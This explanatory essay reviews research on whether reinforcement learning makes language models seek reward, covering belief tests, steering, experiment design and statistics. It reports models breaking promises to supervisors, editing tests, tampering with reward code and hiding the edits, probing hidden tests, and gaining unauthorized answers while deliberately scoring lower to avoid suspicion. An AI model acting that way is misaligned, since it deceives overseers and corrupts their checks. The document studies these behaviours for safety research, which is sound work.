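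On short Python problems, the estimated probability that the gap had grown was practically 100 per cent for each of the grader's three opponents. On coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, it was only 17 per cent when users opposed the grader.

Coding habits matter little, so they also tested honesty. In one task, the model can get the access it needs only by promising a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish the job without that tool. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each broke its promise.

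| Snapshot | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The log-odds gap is the difference between the two logits. For the late snapshot it is ln(0.87/0.13) − ln(0.09/0.91) = 1.90 + 2.31, or about 4.2. For the early one it is ln(0.40/0.60) − ln(0.24/0.76) = −0.41 + 1.15, or about 0.75. Changing the beliefs therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late snapshot and by about 2 in the early one. Log-odds make the snapshots easier to compare because a rate already near 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move.

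The early result is harder to interpret because both early copies broke their promises much less often than the early snapshot had before it read any documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent whichever behaviour they said the grader wanted. The late copy that believed the grader wanted completion broke its promise 87 per cent of the time, close to its snapshot's original rate, so this belief did not make the model more dishonest, while the other belief made it far more honest. This is consistent with the late snapshot having already assumed that the grader wanted the task finished. In a second task, where the model could falsify regulatory reports, the gap between the two copies was again small for the early snapshot and large for the late one.

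Part of the increase might reflect better recall rather than a change in motivation. The documents' claims appeared more often in later snapshots' reasoning, even in responses of similar length. On ten of the sets of coding tasks, the rate of such mentions among the longest responses rose from about 1 to 11 per cent. To control for this, Højmark and colleagues kept only the responses in which the model correctly recalled an authority's preference. The average gap in the grader's favour still grew, but the filter left at most 1.1 per cent of the early snapshot's responses on each of those ten sets.

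Another problem with the filter is that recall may depend on the model's goals. The version of gpt-oss-120b trained to please OpenAI's leadership correctly stated European law's preference only 27 per cent of the time when its training documents set that preference against the leadership's. It scored 100 per cent after training on the documents about European law alone. In many of its wrong answers, it recalled both preferences and chose the leadership's. A reward-seeker may likewise bring up the grader's preference more readily, so removing differences in recall could also remove some of the reward-seeking.

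They also tested two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, which had learned to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained them with reinforcement learning. For one coding habit on short problems, the average over the grader's three opponents rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood's researchers had already judged that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking faster. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so a habit of editing tests doesn't explain why they switched to the grader's preferred style.

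These results come mostly from short tasks, and the evidence of growth comes from a single training run. A null result would be hard to interpret, as with the attempts to produce habits. If a new model showed no gap, it might not be a reward-seeker, or the documents might not have changed the beliefs it acts on. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked.

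### Reward without the task

Suppose an agent writing a program gives reward a weight of 1 and finishing the task a weight of 5. It will switch quotation marks whenever it believes the grader prefers the other kind, because the program works either way, but it won't abandon the program for a higher score.

In Turner's proposed test for a reward optimizer, the agent must choose between getting the reward and finishing the task, because it can't do both. For the rubbish-collecting robot, one lever could press the trainer's button and leave the rubbish on the floor, while another could clear the floor and disconnect the button. The robot would have to know what both levers did, and choose before either had produced a result.

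The experimenter could also vary the number of presses offered. If the robot clears the floor when the alternative is four presses but takes the presses when the alternative is six, it values a clean floor at about five presses, assuming each extra press is worth as much to it as the last. Measuring this exchange rate would be more informative than classifying the robot as a reward optimizer or not.

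Turner has set strict conditions for accepting that a language model seeks reward. The model must choose reward without the task more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks. It must have acquired this preference through ordinary reinforcement learning rather than from instructions or demonstrations. It must also try to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with it, rather than find an unintended way to finish the task. Turner considers this outcome more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already know about reward when reinforcement learning begins, but he still predicts that it won't happen spontaneously.

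The broken promises don't meet these conditions, because finishing the task was also what the grader supposedly rewarded, and only honesty conflicted with it. Højmark and colleagues come closer in another test, where they ask the model for an odd number but attach data describing a grader that rewards even ones. In a transcript they chose as an example, a late o3 snapshot gave an even number to satisfy the grader. But a model could take the attached data as part of its instructions, and giving an even number doesn't interfere with the reward signal.

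### Steering what the model represents about the grader

Researchers can also test a trained model by changing its internal activity. They first look for a direction in that activity that tracks some concept. They often do this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the network's activations. They then add or subtract that direction while the model runs, which is called *steering*. The weights stay the same, so the model can't be learning anything new.

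Højmark and colleagues summarize results of this kind from two of Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Probes showed that Claude Fable 5 represented training environments differently depending on how easy they were to hack, and the difference grew during training. Steering the model against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

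The steering result is causal evidence that Fable 5 used its representation of the grader. It is weaker evidence that the model wanted the grader's approval. A model that only wanted to do the task well might use the same representation to work out what a correct answer looks like, and it would then also score worse without it. Steering can also harm performance in general, so a useful comparison would be to steer equally hard along an unrelated direction.

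An experiment closer to the belief test would change only what the model represents about the grader's preference. If researchers could find directions for "the grader wants single quotes" and "the grader wants double quotes", they could steer copies of the model in opposite ways and measure how much their use of quotation marks differs. This would avoid the side effects of training on thousands of documents, but the researchers would have to show that the directions changed the model's beliefs rather than directly making it type one kind of quotation mark.

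### What the tests leave tied

A model that follows its beliefs about the grader may want approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking because, while the grader is watching, both kinds of model do what they think it rewards. A clean result also does not show how training produced the disposition.

Outcome devaluation suggests a way to test why a model seeks approval. The experimenter would convince the model that its score no longer affects whether anyone modifies it, just as Adams and Dickinson made a food no longer worth earning. A model that wanted approval only to avoid modification should then stop pursuing it, while one that wanted approval for its own sake should continue. But a model that continued might still want approval as a means to something else the experimenter hadn't considered.

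Mallen, writing for Redwood Research, argues that reward-seeking is one of several closely related motivations. A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* wants a high total reward for the current episode. A *return-on-the-action seeker* wants a high return for its current action, meaning the rewards that follow the action, with later ones discounted. A *deployment influence seeker* wants to shape what the AI does once developers deploy it, and will sacrifice reward to do so.

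The return-on-the-action seeker and the reward-on-the-episode seeker behave alike when a single reward comes at the end of the episode, but discounting can lead them to choose differently when rewards come at different times. Suppose one action brings a reward of 1 immediately, another brings 1.2 three steps later, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. The return-on-the-action seeker values the delayed reward at 1.2 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.87, so it takes the immediate one. The reward-on-the-episode seeker waits for the larger total.

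To distinguish models that seek reward from models that seek influence, Mallen suggests *honest tests*. Developers truthfully offer the model full control of its weights and training inside an isolated container, then watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about the current reward should take the offer, even if it realizes the developers may not deploy it afterwards. An influence seeker has a reason to refuse, and so does a schemer, which wants influence to pursue some later goal. Changing what the model believes about deployment should distinguish them in a similar way.

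| Motivation | Believes the grader prefers single quotes | Believes developers won't deploy the top scorer | Honest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on the episode | Uses single quotes | Still aims for the top score | Sets its reward to the maximum |
| Influence in deployment | Uses single quotes | Aims lower | Leaves its reward alone |
| Scheming | Uses single quotes | Aims lower | Leaves its reward alone |

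These predictions assume idealized agents that believe what they are told. Mallen thinks a model might well distrust the offer and suspect that developers would interrupt it and train against whatever it did. Training on honest tests could increase this distrust by teaching a reward-seeker not to believe them. A model that leaves its reward alone may therefore be well behaved, interested in influence, or suspicious of the offer.

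Influence seekers and schemers still have the same predicted outcomes in all three columns. To tell them apart, an experimenter could convince the model that being deployed would no longer help it reach its later goal. A schemer should then lose interest in deployment, while an influence seeker should not. But the experimenter would need to know what the schemer's later goal was.

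## Planning a complete experiment and checking that it can succeed

To find out how training produces reward-seeking, an experimenter can vary the training and then give every trained copy the same belief test. The experiment below is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has run it.

### One design from start to finish

Suppose the small language model from the earlier test of idle and useful remarks now writes short Python programs. As before, each problem's note names one of two output formats, and the model follows it only after a remark about the grader. It now makes that remark 60 per cent of the time, and a remark about the problem otherwise. The experimenter trains copies under three conditions:

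- Useful remark: the grader accepts only the format in the note, so the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time after the grader remark and 40 per cent after the problem remark.
- Idle remark: the grader accepts both formats but the problems are harder, so the model succeeds 64 per cent of the time after either remark.
- Absent remark: before reinforcement learning begins, the experimenter teaches the model to mention the weather instead of the grader. The rest is the same as in the idle condition.

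All three conditions start with the same overall success rate, because 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64.

The copies come in contingent and yoked pairs, as in Schulz's experiments. After training, the experimenter makes two versions of every copy and trains them on documents that give the grader and users opposite preferences about quotation marks. Quotation marks never affected reward, so a habit learned in training can't produce a gap between the two versions. The main measure is how much larger this belief gap is than it was before the reinforcement learning. Eight pairs per condition require 48 training runs and 96 rounds of document training, not counting controls.

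The active-cognition and reward-prediction accounts yield a prediction about the belief gap only if the experimenter also assumes that a model which thinks about the grader more often relies more on its beliefs about the grader. The desire account also has to be made specific. In the version used here, earning reward through its own actions makes a model seek reward, whatever it writes in its reasoning. The table gives the predicted change in the belief gap.

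| Reward | Grader remark | Active-cognition (literal rule) | Reward-prediction | Desire | Accounts that tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contingent | Absent | No rise | No rise | Rise | Active-cognition, reward-prediction |
| Contingent | Idle | Rise | No rise | Rise | Active-cognition, desire |
| Contingent | Useful | Rise | Rise | Rise | All three |
| Yoked | Absent | No rise | No rise | No rise | All three |
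| Yoked | Idle | Rise | No rise | No rise | Reward-prediction, desire |
| Yoked | Useful | Rise | No rise | No rise | Reward-prediction, desire |

No single cell distinguishes all three accounts, but the predictions of any two differ in at least two cells. The cells where all three predict the same result are still worth running. For example, if the gap rose in yoked copies that never mention the grader, it would mean that something outside all three accounts had changed it.

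Where the remark is present, the first two accounts make the same predictions about how often the model writes it. If the remark spreads but the gap doesn't rise, the added assumption is probably wrong, and the remark's frequency can still test both accounts. This works only because the remark starts above 50 per cent. Under the literal rule, a remark that started below 50 per cent could become less common as the other remark became more common.

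The design has two weaknesses that more runs would not fix. First, a model may represent the grader without writing about it, so a defender of the active-cognition account could accept a small rise in the absent condition without abandoning the account. Second, the experiment can reject only the literal rule, not Turner's revised claim.

### Trying the analysis on simulated data

The prediction table doesn't show whether the experiment could identify the right account from noisy results. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) recommends checking this by *model recovery*. The experimenter simulates the data each account predicts, runs the planned analysis on them, and counts how often the analysis identifies the account used to simulate them.

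Suppose the experimenter first drafts a smaller design with only two cells, contingent reward with an idle remark and contingent reward with a useful one. Each predicted rise is 20 percentage points, and each cell has eight runs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The experimenter plans to choose the account whose predictions are closest to the cell averages and to break ties at random.

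An average of eight runs has a standard error of 20/√8, or about 7.1 points. In the idle cell, the cutoff between a rise of 20 points and no rise is 10, so noise puts the average on the wrong side about 8 per cent of the time. The active-cognition and desire accounts both predict a rise in both cells, so the analysis can't distinguish them better than chance. The last column gives the results for the full design, also with eight runs per cell.

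| Account that produced the data | Draft: identified as active-cognition | Draft: identified as reward-prediction | Draft: identified as desire | Full design: identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active-cognition | 46% | 8% | 46% | 99% |
| Reward-prediction | 4% | 92% | 4% | 97% |
| Desire | 46% | 8% | 46% | 97% |

The full design can distinguish all three accounts because it includes yoked cells and cells without the remark, where the two accounts that the draft design confuses make different predictions. Tripling the number of runs would not be enough on its own. With all 48 runs, the draft design would identify reward-prediction data correctly 99 per cent of the time but still confuse the other two accounts in about half of cases.

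Such a table is easy to misread, because an experimenter with real data knows which account the analysis chose but not which one is true. If the three accounts were equally likely beforehand, the analysis in the draft design would be right 85 per cent of the time when it chose reward-prediction, but only 48 per cent of the time when it chose the desire account. Wilson and Collins give a more extreme example, from simulations of people choosing between two slot machines. Their analysis always identified data from a model that chose at random, but it also attributed so much other data to that model that it was right only 54 per cent of the time when it chose it. It identified data from their most complex model just 30 per cent of the time, but it was right 97 per cent of the time when it chose that model.

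Recovery rates also depend on the effect size and the variation between runs assumed in the simulation. If the true rise is 10 points instead of 20, and the analysis is set up for a 10-point rise, the full design identifies the right account only about 80 per cent of the time. Matching the rates in the table would take 32 runs per cell. An experimenter who doesn't know the effect size should therefore simulate a range of sizes, and use a small pilot to estimate how much runs vary.

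The analysis can also strongly favor one account when all of them are wrong. Suppose reinforcement learning only makes models better at recalling the documents, which raises the gap by 20 points in all six cells. The planned analysis would attribute these data to the active-cognition account about four times in five, because that account predicts a rise in four cells. Comparing the account's predictions with the data cell by cell would expose the mistake, because it predicts no rise in the two cells without the remark. Wilson and Collins recommend this check even when one model clearly fits best. They describe a case in which a model that merely repeats past choices fitted a reward learner's data better than a model that responded to reward, although the repeating model could never have switched when the better option changed.

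### Why intuition is a poor guide to a design

Psychologists have long designed conditioning experiments by finding a situation where two theories predict different results, but this method can fail badly. Melinscak and Bach (2020), in *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments*, simulated one such experiment, backward blocking. In the first stage, an outcome follows two cues presented together. In the second, it follows one of those cues presented alone. The Rescorla-Wagner rule leaves the missing cue's strength unchanged in the second stage, while a more complex version of the rule reduces it.

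In simulations of the experiment, the analysis identified the right model only 59.6 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The two models predicted nearly the same responses to the cues in the two training stages, and the analysis penalized complexity, so it often attributed the complex model's data to the simple one. When a computer searched for better probabilities of each cue and outcome, the success rate rose to 99.8 per cent. For a reversal experiment with four candidate models, where guessing would give 25 per cent, the search raised the success rate from 59.7 to 94.8 per cent. The searches took about 5 and 14 hours on average, which is short compared with training 48 models or running a laboratory study.

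The improved designs were more complicated than the originals. Melinscak and Bach warn that such a design is optimal only for the models the experimenter included, and could do worse than a simple design if those models leave out something important, such as attention. Real subjects might also find the design too complex to learn. If recovery fails even with a better design, *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* advises revising the models before collecting data, since the real experiment would probably be uninformative.

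### How many training runs

One trained copy can answer thousands of questions, but it counts as a single observation of what training does. All of its answers come from the same weights, so they are all affected by the same chance variation in training. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls treating such answers as independent *pseudoreplication* and recommends summarizing each run with one number. It suggests ten runs as a practical minimum and describes thirty as comfortable, so the eight in our example are slightly too few.

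Sampling more responses from each trained copy soon stops making the measured gap much more precise. A rate p estimated from m responses has a sampling variance of p(1 − p)/m, which *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) uses for the accuracy of a single run. With 1,000 responses and a rate of 50 per cent, the standard deviation is 1.6 points, or 2.2 for a gap between two such rates. If the gap also varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 20 points, sampling raises the total only to √(20² + 2.2²) = 20.1 points. A million responses per copy would reduce it to 20.0.

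Real runs may differ less than this, but the differences can still be larger than sampling error. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe with different random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices. Variation between training runs was roughly twice as large as the usual sampling error. An experimenter who trained one contingent copy and one yoked copy could easily mistake this variation for an effect of reward.

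A *sign-flip test* suits paired runs. If contingency makes no difference, each pair's difference was as likely to favour the yoked copy as the contingent one. The test therefore tries all 2ⁿ combinations of signs for the differences from n pairs. The two-sided p-value is the fraction of combinations whose average is at least as far from zero as the real one. If all the real differences have the same sign, only the original combination and the one with every sign reversed are that extreme, so the p-value is 2/2ⁿ.

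| Pairs, all with the same sign | p-value |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.0078 |

With five pairs, the p-value can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05, however large the effect is. With eight it can, but it would be unwise to count on all eight differences being positive. If the average difference equals the standard deviation of the differences and the noise is normal, each pair has an 84 per cent chance of a positive difference, and all eight are positive only about a quarter of the time. If one difference is negative, the p-value is at least 0.0156, and it rises with the size of that difference.

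*Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment via Activity and Error Geometry* (2026) notes that the test assumes signs are exchangeable when there is no effect. Twin copies of a model avoid Church's objection to yoked animals, but pairs from the same starting model may all share a quirk of that model. When Schulz trained three pairs from each of eight further starting models, he averaged each set of three and counted eight observations instead of 24. This experiment should also count one observation per starting model, and each pair should have its own separately trained starting model.

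### One Bayes factor from the prediction table

The prediction in many cells of the table is that there will be no rise. A *Bayes factor*, the probability of the result under one account divided by its probability under another, can support this prediction. A large p-value doesn't support it, because a small or noisy experiment can produce one even when there is a rise.

Suppose the belief gap in yoked copies with an idle remark rises by an average of 4 points. The active-cognition account predicted 20, so it is off by 16, while the desire account predicted zero and is off by 4. The average has a variance of 20²/8 = 50. If the noise is normal, the probability of a result is proportional to exp(−error²/(2 × 50)), which gives

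desire: exp(−16/100) = 0.85

active-cognition: exp(−256/100) = 0.077

The Bayes factor for the desire account over the active-cognition account is 0.85/0.077, or about 11. Someone who had thought the active-cognition account four times as likely as the desire account should now consider the desire account nearly three times as likely. The same result gives a Bayes factor of exactly 1 between the desire and reward-prediction accounts, because both predicted no rise in that cell.

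Contingent copies without the remark can separate those two. If their gap rises by 15 points, the desire account's prediction is off by 5 points and the other two accounts' predictions are off by 15, so the result favors the desire account over each of the others by a factor of exp((225 − 25)/100), or about 7.4. Factors from independent results multiply, so the total factor favoring the desire account over the active-cognition account is about 81.

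These figures depend on how precise each account's prediction was. If the active-cognition account had predicted a rise of around 20 points with a standard deviation of 10, the rise of 4 would have been less surprising, and the factor of 11 would have fallen to about 3.5. An experimenter could protect almost any account by widening its prediction after seeing the data.

### Checks before reading the result

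The belief test needs a positive control, meaning a model that should certainly show the effect. Højmark and colleagues used models they had trained to please a known authority. Here, the experimenter could train a few extra copies to please the grader and give them the same documents. If their gap stays near zero, the test is too weak, and a flat result elsewhere is uninformative. The contingent copies with a useful remark can't serve as this control. All three accounts predict a rise there, but all three could be wrong.

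The experimenter also has to show that the documents changed what the models believe. In early attempts, Højmark and colleagues found that models reliably stated the new belief when asked directly but often failed to bring it up while working on a task, so a quiz alone could miss the failure. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used eight kinds of test, including multiple-choice questions, practical tasks, questions about what would follow if the belief were true, and requests for the model to criticize its own answer. If the two versions of a copy give different answers in the quiz but the same answers in the other tests, the documents probably changed only what the model can recite. The remarks need the forced comparison described earlier, where any difference in success would mean that the supposedly idle remark affects performance.

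Reward counts should match exactly within each pair in every batch, which can be checked in the training logs. They could differ if, for example, the program discards a yoked copy's unfinished responses along with their rewards. The yoked copy's rewards must also be unrelated to its answers. If both members of a pair see the same problems in the same order, rewards will tend to arrive on easy problems, where the yoked copy is also more likely to be right. This would appear as a correlation between its rewards and its correct answers, and giving it the problems in a different order would fix it. Before training, Schulz checked for independence in every schedule where rewards were supposed to be unrelated to the answers.

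The useful and idle conditions are harder to match for reward, because copies that learn to use the remark may go from 64 to 80 per cent success. An extra set of idle copies, given problems easy enough that they succeed 80 per cent of the time, would show whether the amount of reward affects the belief gap.

A no-reward reference arm shows how the gap changes without reward learning. Every copy in the experiment could also practise a second, unrelated task from correct examples, and the reference copies would practise only that task. If the reference copies' gap rises as much as the contingent copies' gap, reward did not cause the rise. If it stays flat while the yoked copies' gap falls, the difference between the contingent and yoked twins comes from harm to the yoked copies rather than from a benefit of control.

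Yoked copies can't replace the reference arm, because random reward may change a model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports that clipping under random reward makes a model's outputs more concentrated, and that random reward improved scores in the Llama and QwQ model families as well as in Qwen-Math. In our example, more concentrated outputs could raise the grader remark above 60 per cent in the yoked copies, as the literal active-cognition rule predicts. Clipping has no effect until the model has moved away from the version that wrote the responses, so making only one update per batch of new responses avoids it.

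Finally, before training starts, the experimenter should write down the predictions, the number of runs, the main measure and the rules for excluding a run. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares two network architectures, fixed the task, the training budget and the method for choosing its 30 random seeds in a plan file before the first run. This makes it hard to add runs until the result looks right or to drop seeds that weaken it. A mismatch between the dated file and the final analysis, such as nine pairs instead of eight or a belief gap measured on a different coding habit, would show that the plan wasn't followed. The file is too vague, and the experimenter isn't ready to start, if a colleague can't fill in the prediction table from the file alone.

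## Errors in moving from credit assignment to values

An experimenter can follow a good plan exactly and still draw a false conclusion about what the agent wants. Evidence about credit assignment shows how reward changed the agent, but inferring the agent's values from that evidence requires a further premise, which people on both sides of the debate about reward have left out.

| Inference | Missing premise | Evidence that would supply it |
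|---|---|---|
| The update rule favours reward, so the trained agent aims at reward | The agent works out what earns reward and chooses accordingly | Its choices change when the source of reward changes, without any update to its weights |
| Training selected for reward, so the agent desires reward | Reward-seeking scored better than other motives or was easier to learn | How often each motive occurred in training, and how well it scored |
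| Reward only strengthens what is already there, so no desire for reward can form | The agent has no thoughts about reward while it is earning reward | What the agent represents before and during training |
| The agent games its tests, so it seeks reward | It games them because it believes this earns reward | It stops when it believes that gaming no longer pays |
| The agent writes "to get higher reward", so reward is its goal | The sentence describes what drives the action | The action changes when its beliefs about reward change |
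| One learner desires reward, or doesn't, so another is the same | The two learn in similar ways from similar starting points | The same test on both |

### Reading the goal off the update rule

In the update rule η × (R − b) × slope, the reward R is part of the training program, which can raise a robot's average reward even if the robot's network contains nothing about presses. A trained agent is therefore not necessarily trying to maximize reward, even though a standard textbook defines reinforcement learning as learning how to act so as to maximize a numerical reward signal. Turner criticizes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio for claiming that the agent is trying to do so by definition.

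The pseudonymous writer gwern gives an example where the same algorithm produces both kinds of agent. REINFORCE trains two networks to choose between two slot machines. The first network has no input and learns to always pick the left machine, which pays. If the payoff moves to the right machine after training, the network keeps picking the left one. The second network has a memory and receives its past rewards as input. After a swap, it picks the wrong machine perhaps five times and then switches, although its weights stay the same.

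A careful gambler would need about five failures before switching machines. Suppose the good machine pays 75 per cent of the time, the bad one pays 25 per cent, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that they have just swapped. The odds of a swap start at 1 to 99, and each failure triples them. After four failures they are 81 to 99, so staying is still the better bet. After five they are 243 to 99, so switching is better.

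gwern concludes that we can't infer from "this algorithm doesn't plan for reward" that the agents it trains don't plan for it either. So the update rule doesn't tell us the agent's goal in either direction. The swap is a good test, but a network could also pass it with a crude rule such as "change after five failures", which gwern points out would be far cheaper to run. A sign saying where the reward now is would help to separate the two, because a network with only the crude rule would ignore it.

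### Inferring desire from selection

Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to produce more reward-seeking, because tracking the grader earns high reward under almost any reward function. They test this hypothesis. Without the test, their argument would face Turner's objection that natural selection favoured whatever left the most descendants, yet very few men donate sperm to have more descendants.

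The example of human evolution refutes the general rule that selecting for something produces agents that want it. It is weaker evidence about language models, because a model may understand reward before its first update, while our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness. Training can also adjust a model after every batch, but evolution could not correct a person halfway through life.

Selection favours one motive over another only when their success rates differ. Suppose the odds that a robot wants reward rather than tidy floors start at 1 to 20, and each round of training multiplies each motive's share by its success rate. If both motives succeed 95 per cent of the time, the odds stay at 1 to 20 however long training lasts. The behavioral selection model describes this tie. But if the trainer sometimes presses the reward button for things unrelated to tidying, so that the reward-seeker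 succeeds every time and the tidy robot still succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the odds become even after about 58 rounds.

*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up by Højmark and colleagues' team, describes where such differences might come from in language models. Whenever a model correctly identifies what the grader rewards and sees that it conflicts with what its developers intend, training reinforces putting reward first. The team adds that a grader can't reward a model for not trying to get a high score, so reward-seeking may be hard to remove once established.

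If these hypotheses are right, inoculation prompting, which presents the rewarded behaviour as intended, should slow the growth of reward-seeking without stopping it. The prompt could even speed up that growth if it draws the model's attention to a conflict it had not noticed. An experimenter could check this by measuring the belief gap at several points in training, with and without the prompt.

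### Concluding that a desire for reward can't form

Turner made the opposite mistake in 2022 and corrected it in a 2025 essay. He had argued that reward reinforces the computations that lead to it, so reward-seeking would probably have to start early in training to become an agent's main goal. But early in training, the agent doesn't know about reward. He asked why a new robot would think "if putting rubbish away leads to reward, do it" any more than "if putting rubbish away leads to the wall being blue, do it".

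The argument seems to work for people, who value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. But Turner now says he didn't fully understand that language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. Their training data includes text about AI systems that pursue reward, and presumably very little about AI systems that pursue blue walls, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the first episode.

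He gives two other reasons for thinking reward optimization is more likely than he thought in 2022. Models may have learned the stereotype that clever AI systems always seek reward, and may act it out once they see themselves as clever AI systems. He also thinks it would be easy to deliberately train a language model to prioritize reward. He suggests, for example, asking the model to maximize reward while it generates responses, then leaving out that request when training on them. The perfect-labels experiment changed the prompt in the same way, which made thoughts about passing tests more common.

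Anthropic has studied the stereotype by finetuning pretrained models on invented documents. One set described Claude as driven to maximize reward and prone to reward hacking, and the other described the opposite. Models trained on the first set hacked more. Words about reward hacking were about equally common in both sets, so exposure to the topic can't easily explain the difference. But the first set was also larger (149.9 million tokens against 92.3 million), and the extra training could explain some of the difference. Turner proposes a cleaner test of whether reward optimization also appears in a model that has read nothing about AI.

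Turner has another argument that doesn't depend on ignorance of reward. A robot that already cares about tidying could foresee that seizing the button would change its values and leave rubbish on the floor, so it would leave the button alone. He thinks this is roughly why most people don't take up heroin. The argument works only if the robot cares about tidying before it cares much about presses. If both motives start growing in the first episode, as they might in a language model, the robot could end up weighing one against the other.

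### Treating reward hacking as reward-seeking

One critic of Turner's first essay wrote that Claude hacks its rewards because it optimizes reward. Turner replies that "reward hacking" has covered two different things since a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues popularized the term. In *reward optimization*, the system tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the reward function to return the largest possible number. In *specification gaming*, it finds an unintended way to produce work that scores well, for example by writing the expected test answers into a program. Turner thinks nearly all observed reward hacking is specification gaming.

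A single hack is often hard to classify. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model could learn to mark every difficult test as one to skip without any general interest in reward. They also describe a more elaborate case, in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. A narrow habit explains this less convincingly, since the model was collecting information about how it would be scored. But a model whose only goal was to finish the task could also have tried to see the tests.

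Turner's main evidence that models don't optimize reward comes from Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that computed its own reward. Turner reports that it modified the function in 8 of 33,000 trials. Denison and colleagues' own count is higher:

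| Model | Trials | Overwrote its reward | Also edited the tests that would have exposed this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the series of gaming tasks | 32,768 | 45 | 7 |
| Trained only to be helpful | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |

Turner's figure is close to the number of trials in which the model also covered its tracks, and may be a misreading of it. The full count is more than five times as high, but still only 0.14 per cent of trials, so he is right that the behaviour was rare. The second row is harder for him to explain, because at that rate the helpful model would have tampered about 137 times. The training on gaming therefore seems to have caused the tampering, although it never rewarded tampering with the reward code itself.

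The model's motive for tampering is also unclear. The model had earned reward for altering a checklist, so it may have been extending a habit of editing whatever file recorded its success. The absence of tampering in 99.86 per cent of trials doesn't show that the model had no interest in reward. As with a null result in a devaluation test, the model may not have noticed the opportunity, or may not have believed that the edit would raise its score. To use the low rate as evidence against a desire for reward, an experimenter would first have to show that the model knew what the edit would do.

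Turner grants that the tampering experiment covers only part of the subject, because a system can choose actions to get reward without changing the reward code. In 2025 he knew of no experimental data on this behavior, but Højmark and colleagues have since provided some by showing that two models trained to hack also followed their beliefs about the grader more closely.

### Taking a model's reasoning at its word

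Turner lists four things a model might mean by "to get higher reward, I should do X". It may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing the job well, or repeating a way of talking it learned from text about AI. It may want reward as a means to some other goal, or it may value reward for its own sake. Turner argued against only the last of these readings in his first essay. Each reading predicts a different response to some change.

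| Reading | What the experimenter changes | Expected result if the reading is right |
|---|---|---|
| Loose wording | Convinces the model that the grader rewards bad work | It still does good work |
| Learned phrase with no effect | Deletes the sentence, then lets the model continue | It takes the same action |
| Means to another goal | Convinces the model that its score no longer affects that goal | It loses interest in the score |
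| End in itself | Makes the same change to its beliefs | It still pursues the score |

Different accounts can predict the same result when a sentence about reward is deleted from a model's reasoning. If the model has adopted the stereotype of the reward-chasing AI, the sentence may be a learned phrase that also expresses a real motive, and deleting it may change the action. If deleting it changes nothing, the model may still be having the same thought without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues found that the two o3 snapshots that wrote about the grader in up to 32 per cent of transcripts aimed their final action at it in 39 to 42 per cent, so at least 7 per cent of transcripts must have contained the action without the written reasoning.

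The team suggests a version of the second test that needs few resources. The experimenter writes the start of the model's reasoning, for example a recollection that the grader prefers double quotation marks, and lets the model finish. This would show whether such a thought can change the model's behavior, provided the model treats the inserted words as its own.

Even reasoning that clearly concerns scores can be hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos in which the model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Giving up some of its score seems to count against a simple wish for the highest number, but a model that cared only about its score might do the same to keep the score from being cancelled.

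The third and fourth readings are the hardest to tell apart. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes current reward-seeking as probably an end in itself, but says all of the team's results fit both readings. One researcher who has studied o3's reasoning thinks nobody can tell, because the model makes guess after guess about what its testers want it to think they want. Another researcher replied that a schemer would avoid such obvious hacks because they reveal its misalignment. The first answered that a schemer might reasonably expect to get away with them, because developers seldom respond to a hack in a toy test with expensive retraining.

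The team proposes to test the third reading by making the change of belief shown in the table, but its one similar attempt shows how this can go wrong. It trained Kimi K2.5 on documents claiming that a model that scored too well on a benchmark would have its abilities removed, to see whether it would underperform on purpose. Kimi sometimes did, but its reasoning showed that it thought its abilities had already been removed and that it was no longer clever enough to do well. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that it was protecting itself.

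### Carrying a result to a different learner

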